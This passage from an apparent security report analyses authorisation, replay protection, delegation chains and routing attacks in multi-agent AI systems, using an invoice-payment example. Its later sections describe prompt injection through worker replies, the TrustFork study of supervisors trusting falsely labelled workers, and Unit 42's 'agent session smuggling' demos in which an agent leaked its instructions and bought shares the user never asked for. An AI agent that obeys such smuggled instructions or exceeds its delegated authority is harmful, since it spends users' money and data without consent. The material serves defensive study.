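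Laws and colleagues have each agent record the task number and step number of every message it accepts, and refuse to carry out the same step of the same task again. The task number alone wouldn't be enough, because an agent may legitimately receive the same task several times as agents pass it back and forth. An agent can delete its record once the task's deadline has passed, because it would refuse any later copy of the message anyway.

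The message should also name its recipient and its task. Otherwise an attacker could take an order that one payer has already carried out and send it to a second payer, which has never seen the nonce. If the signed order names the first payer and invoice 1182, the second payer will refuse it.

Donno and colleagues use separate nonces for the request and the authorisation. A compromised supervisor can sign a new request with a new nonce and attach an old authorisation to it, and a single nonce on the request wouldn't reveal the reuse. Their full set of checks, including the signatures, took a median of 5.11 milliseconds per request, excluding network delays, whereas a language model may need seconds to respond.

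### How long does the payer have to remember a nonce?

Suppose the payer accepts messages up to 300 seconds old. Computers' clocks never agree perfectly, so it also accepts messages timestamped up to 30 seconds ahead of its own clock.

A message stamped 30 seconds ahead of the payer's clock stays acceptable for the 30 seconds until the clock reaches that time, and then for another 300 seconds. The payer therefore has to store its nonce for 330 seconds after the message arrives. At 50 messages a second, that comes to 330 × 50 = 16,500 nonces, which would take less than two megabytes at 100 bytes each.

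Suppose a developer saves memory by having the payer delete each nonce after 60 seconds. An attacker copies the order for €4,800, which has an accurate timestamp, and resends it every 61 seconds.

| Seconds after the first arrival | Is the timestamp acceptable? | Does the payer remember the nonce? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | No, it is new | Pays €4,800 |
| 30 | Yes | Yes | Refuses |
| 61 | Yes | No | Pays €4,800 again |
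| 122 | Yes | No | Pays €4,800 again |
| 183 | Yes | No | Pays €4,800 again |
| 244 | Yes | No | Pays €4,800 again |
| 305 | No | No | Refuses |

The company has paid €24,000 for a €4,800 invoice, and every payment passed both checks. If the timestamp had been 30 seconds ahead, the attacker could have got one more payment at 305 seconds.

The same problem follows a restart, which erases the list of nonces if the payer keeps it only in working memory, as Donno and colleagues' prototype does. The payer can avoid this by keeping the list in a database. Alternatively, it can refuse every message with a timestamp earlier than 30 seconds after the restart, because it can't have accepted a later timestamp before it went down. Genuine senders would then have to wait about half a minute and send a new message.

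Companies often run several copies of a busy agent. The copies have to share one list of used nonces, or an attacker can send the same order once to each copy. Even with a shared list, two identical orders that arrive at the same moment can both pass if each copy looks up the nonce before the other has saved it. To prevent this, the database has to check and save the nonce in a single step. Donno and colleagues didn't test simultaneous duplicates or multiple copies of an agent, so their perfect results don't cover these cases.

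### Tokens that need a key

Unlike a bearer token, a sender-constrained token works only for a client that also holds a particular private key. Fett and colleagues' standard, DPoP ("Demonstrating Proof of Possession"), constrains OAuth tokens in this way.

When the payer's software asks the bank for a token, it proves that it holds a private key, and the bank ties the token to the matching public key. For every later request, the software uses the private key to sign a short proof containing the web address, the type of request, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. The bank checks the signature and confirms that the token is tied to that key. A thief who has only the token can't produce the proof.

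A thief who also copies the proof can try to send both again. The bank can stop this by remembering the proof's identifier for as long as it would accept the proof, just as the payer remembers nonces. Fett and colleagues note that this isn't always practical, such as when several servers share an address but not their records.

A DPoP proof doesn't cover the body of the request, which in this case contains the amount and the account number. Fett and colleagues left the body out to keep the design simple, and relied on TLS to protect it. An attacker who can change the decrypted request before it reaches the bank could therefore keep the valid proof and replace the account number.

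DPoP also can't stop an attacker who controls the payer's software. Even if the key sits in a secure chip that never releases it, the attacker can ask the chip to sign new proofs. They can also have it sign proofs with future timestamps and use them later from another computer. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who does this to get around the bank's audit controls. The server can prevent this advance signing by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value that the server chose.

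### Replay or retry?

Ordinary software often repeats messages. Many message queues deliver a message again if they don't receive an acknowledgement, because delivering it twice is usually safer than not delivering it at all. A redelivered message and a replayed one are both identical to the original, so the payer can't tell them apart from the message alone. It doesn't need to, because it shouldn't pay twice in either case.

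However, refusing the repeat can cause a different problem. Suppose the payer saves the nonce and then crashes before sending the money. The queue delivers the order again, the payer recognises the nonce and refuses, and the supplier never gets paid.

A retry by the supervisor can cause a duplicate payment without any attacker. If the supervisor doesn't receive a reply from the payer, it may write a new order with a new nonce, timestamp and signature. The new order passes every replay check, so if the first payment went through and only the reply was lost, the company pays twice.

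An idempotency key solves both problems because it identifies the payment, not the message. The supervisor's software creates the key once, when it first decides to pay invoice 1182, and attaches the same key to every retry. The payer stores the key with the result. If a request arrives with the key of a completed payment, the payer returns the old result and doesn't pay again. If the key is on record but the payment is unfinished, the payer checks with the bank whether the transfer went through before continuing. If the key is the same but the amount or account is different, the payer should refuse the request and alert somebody.

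The payer has to store these keys for much longer than 330 seconds, since a supervisor could retry a failed payment the next day. The signed approval also has to include the key, because otherwise a compromised supervisor could attach a new key to an old approval and get a second payment. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* recommends a similar single-use identifier for each action, but with the system refusing the second use instead of returning the earlier result.

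Language models make retries harder to recognise. A conventional program would normally send the same fields again, so the payer could compare the contents. An agent might first send "Pay €4,800 to the paper supplier for invoice 1182" and then retry with "Please settle the outstanding paper invoice (EUR 4,800.00) today". Their fingerprints differ, so an exact comparison treats them as separate orders. A looser comparison could catch this pair, but it could also block payment for a second, genuine delivery of paper at the same price.

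The model shouldn't create the idempotency key either, because it could invent a new one when it rewords the request. Conventional code should create the key when the task begins and attach it to whatever the model writes.

Rewording a message when resending it can also make an honest agent look malicious. Laws and colleagues' protocol treats two different messages signed by one agent for the same step of the same task as proof that the agent is malicious. This assumes that an honest agent signs only one message per step. An agent whose model rewords a message on retry and signs the new version would break that assumption, so its software should store the original message and resend it unchanged.

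### What a replay looks like in the logs

An investigator can usually tell a replay from a retry by comparing the nonce, the message's fingerprint, the times it was sent and received, the connection it came from, the idempotency key and the result.

| What the logs show | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The same nonce twice, with no acknowledgement in between, and a redelivery in the queue's own log | An ordinary redelivery |
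| A new nonce with the same idempotency key, from the usual sender | A retry by the sender |
| The same nonce again after a successful acknowledgement, with no second send in the sender's log and no redelivery in the queue's | A replayed instruction |
| One token in use from two unrelated machines, or DPoP proofs signed with the wrong key | A stolen credential |
| An action that relies on a delegation after the time of its withdrawal | A stale delegation |

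Some of these patterns have innocent causes. Two copies of the same agent may share a token, and a queue may lose an acknowledgement that the payer sent. The strongest sign of a replayed instruction is that the payer's log shows an order received twice, while the supervisor's and the queue's logs each show it sent once. A compromised supervisor could leave the second send out of its log, so the investigator should also check the network's records.

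If the payer has no replay check, its log shows two normal, successful payments and no warning. The investigator then has to look for two bank transfers that rely on a single approval.

The signature on a replayed message identifies the original author, but anyone with a copy could have sent it again. The connection record can narrow down who did, if the system required the sender to authenticate.

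Fett and colleagues warn that attackers can also collect OAuth authorisation codes, which a client exchanges for tokens, from logs of web requests. Operators should therefore log a fingerprint of each token or code instead of the token or code itself. Investigators can still use the fingerprint to match two uses of the same credential, but an attacker who reads the log can't use it in place of the credential.

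## What does a delegation chain prove about who authorised an action?

When the payer orders a transfer, the bank may log it under the finance manager's name, the payer's or both, depending on which token the payer used. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, is the OAuth standard for swapping one token for another, and it distinguishes two arrangements.

Under **impersonation**, the payer gets a token that identifies the finance manager and carries the manager's rights, within any limits the token sets. The bank can't tell the payer from the manager, so its log names only the manager. If someone later disputes the transfer, the log entry looks the same whether the manager ordered it in person or a compromised payer did.

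Under **delegation**, the payer keeps its own identity. The token identifies the payer as the actor and the finance manager as the party it is acting for, so the bank can log both names.

### How token exchange works

An authorization server issues the tokens, and services such as the bank accept them. Suppose the supervisor already has a token to act for the finance manager and uses it to call the payer.

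1. The payer sends the supervisor's token to the authorization server as the "subject token", which shows on whose behalf the payer is asking.
2. It can add an "actor token", which shows who will be acting. It can also name the service it wants to reach and the scope it needs.
3. The server checks the tokens against its policy and issues a new token for the bank. The new token can be narrower than the old one and expire much sooner. In one of the standard's examples it lasts for a minute.
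4. The payer presents the new token to the bank.

The actor token is optional, but without it the server can issue only an impersonation token. The system still works, so a developer who leaves the actor token out may not notice until an investigation that only the finance manager appears in the logs.

The new token contains named statements called claims. The "sub" claim identifies the subject, here the finance manager, and "act" identifies the actor, here the payer. A third claim, "may_act", belongs in the subject token and identifies who may become the actor. If that claim in the manager's token lists only the supervisor, the server can refuse an invoice reader that presents a copy of the token. The server should also make every client prove its identity before an exchange. Jones and colleagues warn that otherwise anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others.

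### A chain of four agents

An act claim can contain another act claim, which records the previous actor. Suppose the supervisor delegates to the approver, the approver delegates to the payer, and the payer hands foreign payments to a currency agent, which calls the bank. The bank would receive a token with roughly these contents:

```
{
  "sub": "finance-manager",
  "aud": "bank",
  "scope": "transfer",
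  "act": {
    "sub": "currency-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "payer",
      "act": {
        "sub": "approver",
        "act": { "sub": "supervisor" }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and the deepest is the earliest. When the bank decides whether to allow the transfer, the standard requires it to consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor. The standard describes the earlier actors as "informational only", so the bank must not rely on them to enforce the company's one firm rule, that no payment goes out without the approver.

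So the bank makes its decision about the currency agent acting for the finance manager. The decision would be the same if the approver were missing from the chain, or if the company had quarantined the approver an hour earlier. The company can still enforce its rule elsewhere. The authorization server can refuse to issue the token without a record of the approval, or the payer's software can require the signed approval described earlier.

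Cancelling a token higher up the chain doesn't necessarily cancel the tokens issued from it. Jones and colleagues treat an exchange as a one-time event that creates no close link between the old token and the new one. Their standard allows operators to pass cancellations down the chain but doesn't require it. If the company cancels the supervisor's token, the currency agent's token may keep working until it expires.

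The nested names are more useful to an investigator, who can read them as a history of the task. Their reliability depends on the authorization server that wrote them, because the standard doesn't require the approver or the payer to sign its own step. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard has no common rules for preserving and validating the path from one exchange to the next. It proposes six formats that would supply such rules and that differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose.

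### The confused deputy

An agent that has more authority than the party making a request can become a confused deputy, like the one with the leaked GitHub token. This could happen in the invoice system even without a leak.

Suppose a marketing employee who isn't allowed to see suppliers' bank details asks the vendor checker for them. The vendor checker queries the supplier database with its own credential, and the database returns the records because that agent is entitled to read them. Delegation tokens can prevent this, because the "sub" claim would name the employee and the database could refuse her. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires services to consider both the agent's identity and the user's.

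Now suppose a compromised reporter, working for the finance manager, asks the vendor checker for every supplier's account number "for the evening summary". The manager and the vendor checker are both allowed to see those numbers, but the reporter is not. The token lists the reporter only as an earlier actor, which the database must ignore. The database therefore checks only the manager and the vendor checker, and returns the list.

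### Authorisation propagation

In *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Tallam (2026) studies how to keep authority within its proper limits as it passes from agent to agent. Tallam calls this problem authorization propagation, argues that it would remain even if no agent ever fell for a prompt injection, and divides it into three parts.

**Transitive delegation** is the question of how much authority reaches the third or fourth agent in a chain. If every agent inherits all of the user's rights, an agent that only has to summarise a file can also delete it. If every agent uses only its own rights, some tasks can't be finished and others produce confused deputies. Tallam argues that the user's permission should be necessary at every step but never sufficient, and that no agent should gain authority by being further down the chain. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes several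 ways to limit a delegation, such as attaching conditions, setting an expiry time, or capping the number of times agents may pass it on.

**Aggregation inference** occurs when an agent combines information it was allowed to read into something the user isn't allowed to know. Tallam cites an attack that splits a forbidden request into harmless-looking subtasks and succeeded in 71% of cases across 14 business scenarios. Checking each subtask wouldn't stop the attack, since each one is permitted. Tallam offers no general solution, but recommends recording which sources contributed to each result and banning particular combinations.

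Combining sources can also produce a misleading answer when an agent is correctly refused access to one of them. In Tallam's worked example, an analyst asks for a summary of liabilities that could change a company's valuation. The retrieval agent can read the deal documents but not a restricted committee memo about a possible liability. A third agent then writes the summary from the material available to it. The analyst may be entitled to that partial answer, but would be badly misled if the agent presented it as complete.

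**Temporal validity** concerns permissions that change while the work is under way. If a system checks permissions only at the start, an agent may read a file after somebody has restricted it. Checking at every access avoids this but can stop a job halfway. Checking before delivery keeps a forbidden result from the user, but by then the agents have read the data and used the computing time.

Short-lived tokens help less with agents than with human users, because agents work faster. If a token stays valid for a minute after permission is withdrawn, an agent that makes ten requests a second can make 600 more. If the agent had to renew its permission after every 20 requests, it could make at most 20 more, however fast it worked. Tallam cites an analysis by Parakhin in which limits on the number of requests reduced unauthorised operations 120-fold. The reduction in a real system depends on the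 agent's speed, the token's lifetime and the number of requests the operator allows.

Tallam also found such failures in a business AI platform already in use, with no attacker involved. When the platform failed to tie a user's session to a workspace, its gateway silently gave the session platform-wide scope. In another fault, the platform reported that a user had successfully entered a workspace but hadn't applied the workspace's limits. In both cases the user had logged in properly, and a record of who was logged in would have looked normal. These are a few bugs from one platform, so they don't show how common the problem is, but they make it more plausible that ordinary engineering produces it.

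### The Agentic Principal Chain

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes the Agentic Principal Chain (APC), which reduces an agent's authority each time a task is delegated. A "principal" here is any party with its own identity, starting with the human user. Every tool call must go through a gateway that holds a signed record of the session's permissions. The language model can't change this record, whatever text it reads.

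Scope in APC has four parts: the resources an agent may use (R), the kinds of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D), and combinations of actions that nobody may perform in the same session (X). When one agent delegates to another, the gateway combines the delegator's scope with the scope that the recipient's role allows:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The recipient keeps only the resources, actions and data classes that appear in both scopes, but must obey all the prohibitions from both. The example below shows how this could work for the supervisor and the payer.

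| Part of the scope | Supervisor | Payer's role | Payer, for this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Invoices, ledger, bank | Ledger, bank, payroll | Ledger, bank |
| Actions | Read, write, pay, email | Read, write, pay | Read, write, pay |
| Data classes | Internal, confidential | Internal | Internal |
| Prohibited combinations | Read and email outside | Change a supplier's account and pay | Both |

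The payer loses its access to payroll while it works for the supervisor, because the supervisor has no payroll access to delegate. This prevents one common kind of confused deputy problem, in which a compromised supervisor borrows the payer's extra authority. The vendor checker would likewise lose access to the supplier database when the reporter asked it for account numbers, provided the gateway treated that request as a delegation from the reporter.

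The prohibited combinations cover actions that are allowed individually but harmful together. For example, an agent that is allowed to read confidential files and send email could leak the files by doing both. The gateway records which kinds of action have taken place in the session and blocks any action that would complete a prohibited pair. Muruaga also defines longer prohibited sequences, because an attacker might copy the data into a harmless-looking file before sending it.

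Muruaga also gives each session six budgets, which limit the number of delegations, the total blast radius, the number of irreversible effects, the sensitivity of the data, combinations across different domains, and computing cost. An agent can't negotiate a higher limit, and limits can only stay the same or fall as the task moves down the chain.

### Why the possible damage can't grow down the chain

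In APC, an agent's blast radius is the set of resources it could still reach. Working out what a compromised agent has already affected takes other records. The operator rates every resource between 0 and 1 by how many people or systems it affects, how hard its effects are to reverse, and how sensitive its data is. Muruaga's default weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If a company scored its payment system at 0.3, 0.8 and 0.3, the rating would be:

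(0.4 × 0.3) + (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.3) = 0.5

An agent can reach a resource only if the resource is in its scope and the resource's rating fits within the agent's remaining budget. If the payer has a ceiling of 0.6 and the session has already used 0.2, 0.4 remains. The payment system is rated 0.5, so the gateway refuses the payment even though the system is in the payer's scope.

The refusal depends on how much the session has already used, not on whether the payment is correct. The same transfer would have fitted within 0.6 and gone through if the payer had acted before the session used anything. Ceilings set too low will therefore block legitimate payments late in a long task. The ceiling also shrinks with each delegation. Muruaga multiplies it by 0.7 each time by default, so if the payer called the currency agent at this point, the currency agent would have a ceiling of 0.42 and only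 0.22 left to use.

Muruaga proves that an agent can never have a larger blast radius than the agent that delegated to it. The proof has three steps.

1. The gateway forms the new scope by intersection, so the recipient's resources are all among the delegator's resources.
2. The recipient's ceiling is no higher than the delegator's, and it inherits at least as much used budget. It therefore has no more budget left.
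3. Every resource that fits within a smaller remaining budget also fits within a larger one. Anything the recipient can reach, the delegator could therefore reach too.

The same argument applies to every later delegation in the chain. An attacker who takes over the payer can reach only what the payer's position allows. However, the theorem still holds if the blast radius stays the same at every step, so a company that gives every agent the same broad role gets very little protection. An attacker who takes over the supervisor also starts near the top of the chain, with most of the authority intact.

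The theorem covers a single chain, but a supervisor often starts several workers at once. If the gateway kept a separate count for each worker, two workers could each use up the same remaining 0.4. The gateway therefore has to keep one count for the session and update it before each action runs.

### How well did it work?

Muruaga's tests use 3,154 instances, most of them from three public benchmarks of attacks on agents. AgentDojo simulates office work, banking, travel booking and the Slack messaging service. InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench (ASB) supply prepared attacks that the gateway either blocks or lets through. Some of the instances overlap because two of the test sets come from the same AgentDojo tasks.

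Muruaga ran the AgentDojo security tests with software that inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the first legitimate one, as if the attacker already controlled the model. This tested the gateway separately from the model's own resistance to injection.

| Benchmark and attack | Succeeded without APC | Succeeded with APC |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
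| AgentDojo: destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo: manipulating records or bookings | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent: stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| ASB: disruptive attacks | 100% | 0% |
| ASB: stealthy attacks | 100% | 30.0% |

The 0% results come mostly from the list of prohibited combinations, so they depend on someone having included the right ones. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list for InjecAgent, data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%.

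The 60.4% figure is the most relevant to the invoice system. It covers cases where the attacker needed only one action, which the agent was allowed to take. A payment with a changed account number is such a case, because paying from the company's bank account is the payer's job and the account number is just a detail of the call. Muruaga leaves checks on such details to other tools. APC can require separate approval for a high-impact action and tie that approval to the exact details, but this protects the money only if the approver knows the right account number.

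The gateway also stopped the agent from finishing some legitimate tasks. Across 949 AgentDojo cases, the completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points under the strict settings, and by 8.6 points when a simulated human could approve actions that needed approval. Banking had the worst result, with completion falling from 68.8% to 50.0% under the strict settings and to 58.8% with approvals. The checks themselves added less than a millisecond of delay.

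Progent, a system that uses handwritten rules, also reduced the attack success rate to 0% in Muruaga's comparison and completed about as many tasks. Progent doesn't narrow the scope at every delegation, so the benchmark results provide little evidence about whether narrowing helps. The evidence for narrowing in APC is the proof and 99 delegation scenarios, with chains of two to eight steps, all of which came out as expected. Muruaga designed those scenarios, so they mainly show that the software follows the model.

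The proofs and tests assume the attacker can't compromise the gateway, the identity provider, the signing keys or the log store. The baseline attacker controls one party in the chain. Muruaga argues that the limit on blast radius still holds if several parties are compromised, since it doesn't depend on their behaviour. But APC keeps a separate history of actions for each session, so an attacker can read a confidential file in one session and send it out in another. Muruaga tried this and the gateway allowed it. None of the tests were on a system in commercial use.

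*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that a few early proposals agree on the main ideas: preserve the chain, narrow the scope at each step, tie authority to a particular task, and keep evidence for an audit. It calls this a shared intuition, not yet a consensus. Tallam describes an alternative, designed by Prakash, that puts the narrowing in the token itself, so each agent can add restrictions but can't remove them. These tokens rejected all 600 attacks in Prakash's tests, but they don't address cases where agents combine permitted data into a forbidden result.

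### Where the standards stand

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the main technical standards for the internet, has no finished standard for AI agents' identity and permissions. The most advanced effort is a draft by Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta. The draft treats an agent as ordinary software that needs an identity, and combines existing standards instead of inventing a new one.

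Under the draft, an access token carries the agent's name in the "client_id" claim and the user's in "sub". The language model must never have access to the agent's credentials, so that injected text can't make it reveal them. Every audit record must include the agent, the user if there is one, the resource, the requested action, the decision, the time and an identifier that connects related requests. Clicking "allow" in the agent's own window authorises an action only if the authorization server issues a corresponding grant that a service can verify.

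Version 03 of the draft appeared in July 2026. By 9 September the IETF's working group on software identity had adopted the work and replaced Kasselman and colleagues' document with a new draft under the group's own name. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the subject, but the text can still change a great deal. *Workload Authorization Grant*, by Carleton (2026) of Anthropic, already applies the framework to platforms that run many agents for each customer.

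Existing standards for logging in and issuing tokens are mature. For those tasks, it is fair for IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an insider's account of the draft, to claim that "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." The claim is less convincing for delegation chains. Prasad and colleagues propose new rules for validating a chain, and McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds that existing standards have no consistent way to represent a delegated actor across different types of token. Both proposals are still drafts. In the four-agent example, the bank has no standard way to verify that the approver took part, however many existing standards it combines.

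In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. It has been gathering views from industry under its AI Agent Standards Initiative. The law firm Pillsbury describes planned listening sessions with the finance, health care and education sectors, and a separate project on agents' identity and authorisation. NIST released the concept paper for that project, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), in February and took comments until 2 April. The paper consists mostly of questions, such as how a company should identify its agents and which existing standards need to change. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the project would look at ways to trace an action to the agent that took it and then to the human who delegated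 the permission.

### Did the user want this?

Suppose the token names the finance manager and every agent, each agent has signed its step, the gateway has narrowed the scope at each delegation, and nobody has revoked anything. An investigator can then establish that the manager gave the supervisor some authority, and that the payment fell within the part of that authority passed down to the payer.

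The manager, though, wrote "please clear the overdue items before Friday" without defining a scope. The supervisor's model interpreted "overdue items" as unpaid supplier invoices, but she may have wanted someone to chase customers who owed the company money. The supervisor then requested permission to pay, and every later step followed the rules. Kasselman and colleagues call the original request the agent's "mission" and explicitly exclude from their draft how it is translated into permissions.

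APC narrows this gap by having the user or their software declare the purpose of a session at the start, including which resources and actions it needs. The gateway can then refuse an action that doesn't fit, but it compares only broad kinds of action. Muruaga simulated a compromised model in 609 AgentDojo attacks. Eighteen succeeded despite APC, and in 14 of those the attacker's action was of the same kind as the user's task. Twelve of the 14 created calendar events, which the gateway allowed because the user's own task also involved writing data.

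A more specific approval would help. If the manager approves €4,800 to a named supplier for invoice 1182, the investigator knows she agreed to that payment and not just to "clearing overdue items". But like the approver's signature, the record doesn't show that the account number she saw was the right one.

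## How does a compromise change which agent gets which task?

In the invoice system, the supervisor decides which agent works next and what that agent may do. An attacker who can influence these decisions doesn't need to forge an approval or steal a token. The supervisor itself will call the payer too early or give the wrong agent access to supplier records, and its messages will carry valid signatures and genuine authority. Investigators therefore have to examine the routing (who gives which task to whom).

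### How a supervisor chooses the next agent

The simplest supervisor is conventional code that calls the invoice reader, the vendor checker, the approver and the payer in that order. Nothing a worker writes can change the order unless the code branches on that output. For example, a developer might add a shortcut that lets invoices from long-standing suppliers skip the vendor checker. A compromised invoice reader can then report a long-standing supplier's name with the attacker's account number, and the code will skip the one agent that would have compared the two.

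Many supervisors leave the choice to a language model, which works in a loop:

1. The supervisor's software puts together a text containing the task, the descriptions of the available agents and the results so far.
2. The model reads the text and names the next agent and its assignment.
3. The software sends the assignment.
4. When the worker replies, the software adds the reply to the text and the loop starts again.

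Ben Naim (2026), in *Detecting Threats in Multi-Agent Orchestration Systems*, describes how common toolkits assign tasks to agents. In LangGraph, the developer defines a graph of the agents and the permitted moves between them. CrewAI either runs tasks in sequence or lets a manager agent assign them. In an AutoGen group chat, a model picks which agent speaks next, so the order varies from run to run even without an attacker.

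Step 4 is the weak point because the worker's reply is added to the same text as the supervisor's own instructions. A reply that describes a problem and recommends a particular agent to solve it may look like a helpful status report. The invoice reader has no permission to call the payer, but it doesn't need that permission if its reply leads the supervisor to make the call.

A program's control flow is the order in which its parts run. In March 2025, Triedman and colleagues published an early study of how attackers can hijack control flow in multi-agent systems. In their attacks, text in web pages or files led the systems to hand work to agents that could run code. Such an attack can succeed even if the worker that reads the text doesn't obey it. If the invoice reader resists a hidden instruction but quotes it in its report, the supervisor's model still reads the instruction and may follow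 it. Testing each agent separately for resistance to injection therefore doesn't show that the whole system will resist.

### Agents chosen for the identity they claim

Most tests of these attacks record only whether the attacker succeeded. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines the supervisor's decisions along the way, especially how much it relies on the label each worker displays.

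Each task in their benchmark, TrustFork, gives a supervisor four workers. One of them ignores a danger, carries out an attack or tries to gain authority, while the other three serve the user. The supervisor can't change files itself, so every change goes through a worker it has chosen. A worker's label may give its model, its tier (top-end or cheaper), or whether it belongs to the same model family as the supervisor. The researchers could show the supervisor a false label without revealing the worker's real model.

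In one run, a user asked for more disk space, and the system had a cleaning script that deleted every cache directory. The supervisor let a worker falsely labelled as a member of the supervisor's own family run the script. The worker that really belonged to that family only inspected the script, and another worker checked the result after the files had been deleted.

The benchmark has 1,890 tasks and 27,826 valid runs. The runs cover eight supervisor models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, in three harnesses (the software that runs the agents and carries messages between them). The table shows the results for one harness, OpenCode, when the labels were false.

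| False label | What the researchers counted | True label | False label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model family | Supervisor obtained the risky worker's response | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| Model family | Risky worker received part of the work | 62.3% | 77.7% |
| Model family | Risky worker's response governed what was done | 18.1% | 25.3% |
| Model name | Risky worker received part of the work | 64.2% | 79.1% |
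| Tier | Supervisor called the risky worker first | 12.3% | 33.9% |

The paper emphasises the first row, where the rate nearly triples. However, it isn't obvious how the risky worker could receive work in 62.3% of tasks when the second row shows that the supervisor obtained its response in only 25.9%. The third row matters most for harm, and its rate rises by about seven percentage points.

Some of the increase may not come from the labels, because in the paper's worked examples the set of models behind the workers changes along with the label. If the main comparison works the same way, it mixes the effect of a false label with the effect of different workers.

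Mao and colleagues also report that when another worker contradicted the risky one, the supervisor still followed the risky one in 72.0% of cases, averaged over the 16 combinations of model and harness. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48.6% of cases in OpenCode and Kimi K2.6 in all of them. The risky worker kept its authority after a contradiction in only 760 runs, or 2.7% of the total. Far more often, the supervisor had no contradiction to consider. Even when it had to consult all four workers, 48.8% of tasks produced no evidence against any response.

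A contradiction helped most when it arrived early. The risk spread in 13.4% of tasks when the supervisor revised its decision before the first action, and in 56.5% when it did so afterwards. Once a worker had completed the dangerous action, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases.

The researchers then tried three defences with one supervisor model, Minimax-M3. Proving that the labels were genuine increased the final harm in two harnesses (from 17.6 to 24.1 and from 20.6 to 23.4 on their scale) and barely changed it in the third. A genuine label shows which model a worker runs on, not what the worker is trying to do, and the proof may have made the supervisor trust the label more. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements, mostly of how the supervisor made decisions, but final harm rose slightly in two of the three harnesses, so hidden labels should not be relied on alone. Requiring a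 check before any change gave mixed results and more than doubled the time per task in OpenCode, from 153 to 341 seconds.

A language model also scored the runs. Its scores agreed reasonably well with experts' scores on 96 of them, but small differences between the defences could be noise.

Investigators need logs that record each agent's fixed identifier and network address. A log that records only displayed names will show "vendor checker" no matter which program did the work.

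### Extra instructions in an open session

A remote agent can also redirect the supervisor while working on a task it received legitimately. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this in late 2025 and called it agent session smuggling.

Under A2A, two agents can exchange several messages about one task and remember the earlier ones. A malicious remote agent uses this to add its own requests between the original question and the final answer. It can adapt each request to the previous reply, which instructions hidden in a document can't do. The user normally sees only the final answer.

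Unit 42 set up a financial assistant that asked a malicious research assistant for market news. In one demonstration, the research assistant asked harmless-looking questions, and the financial assistant gradually revealed its instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the financial assistant's log, the request for news is in row 10, the answer is in row 28, and the smuggled exchange is in the 17 rows between them. In the other demonstration, the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user hadn't asked for. In its log, the request is in row 7, the answer is in row 12, and the unauthorised activity is in the four rows between them.

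In the invoice system, the remote agent could belong to an outside firm that does the vendor checks. The supervisor asks whether the paper supplier's account is correct. Before answering, the firm's agent asks which other agents the supervisor works with, then says it needs a small test payment to confirm the account. The supervisor assigns the payment to the payer, and the firm's agent then answers the original question correctly.

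Both agents authenticated properly throughout. Palo Alto Networks says that the attack exploits the trust agents place in each other, not a flaw in A2A, and that the risk is lower when one company controls all the agents. Its researchers had not seen the attack in the wild. The two demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but they don't measure how often it would work.

The company recommends asking a person to confirm sensitive actions through a channel the model can't influence. It also suggests comparing every message from the remote agent with the original request and ending the session if the conversation drifts. That comparison can be hard, as with the test payment, because a payment to check an account is at least related to a question about that account.

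### Protocol pivoting

Agents use MCP to reach tools and A2A to reach each other, and an attacker may enter through one and do damage through the other. *Protocol Pivoting*, a May 2026 preprint, describes three versions of this attack. In the first, an attacker starts with a tool connected through MCP and gains the authority of agents connected through A2A. In the second, a false agent joins through A2A and gains access to tools. In the third, text from one protocol influences what an agent does through the other. For example, if a document tool returned an invoice with a hidden instruction, and the supervisor passed that instruction to the payer as an ordinary assignment, the attack would have crossed from MCP to A2A.

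The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin published an update on his findings in October 2026. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, he had reported the same type of MCP flaw to Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate (DINUM) and the Indonesian city of Tangerang, and all five had fixed it. Mohiuddin says five MCP servers of the US federal government, including one for veterans' claims, still have unresolved findings.

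The flaw is server-side request forgery, in which an MCP server requests a web address supplied by an agent without checking where it leads. Whoever steers the agent can then make the server contact internal company systems that outsiders can't reach.

Google's flaw, in MCP Toolbox for Databases versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0, has a severity score of 8.0 out of 10. The toolbox didn't restrict redirects or check the addresses it connected to. In JPMorgan's documentation server, one tool checked each address against a list of permitted domains, but another fetched anything the caller asked for. Mohiuddin rates that flaw as medium severity.

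*ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, a Russian-language report on the technology site iXBT, also describes a flaw in a tool from the security company Rapid7. The flaw scored only 2.7, and Rapid7 fixed it in September. According to the report, Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec thinks protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection.

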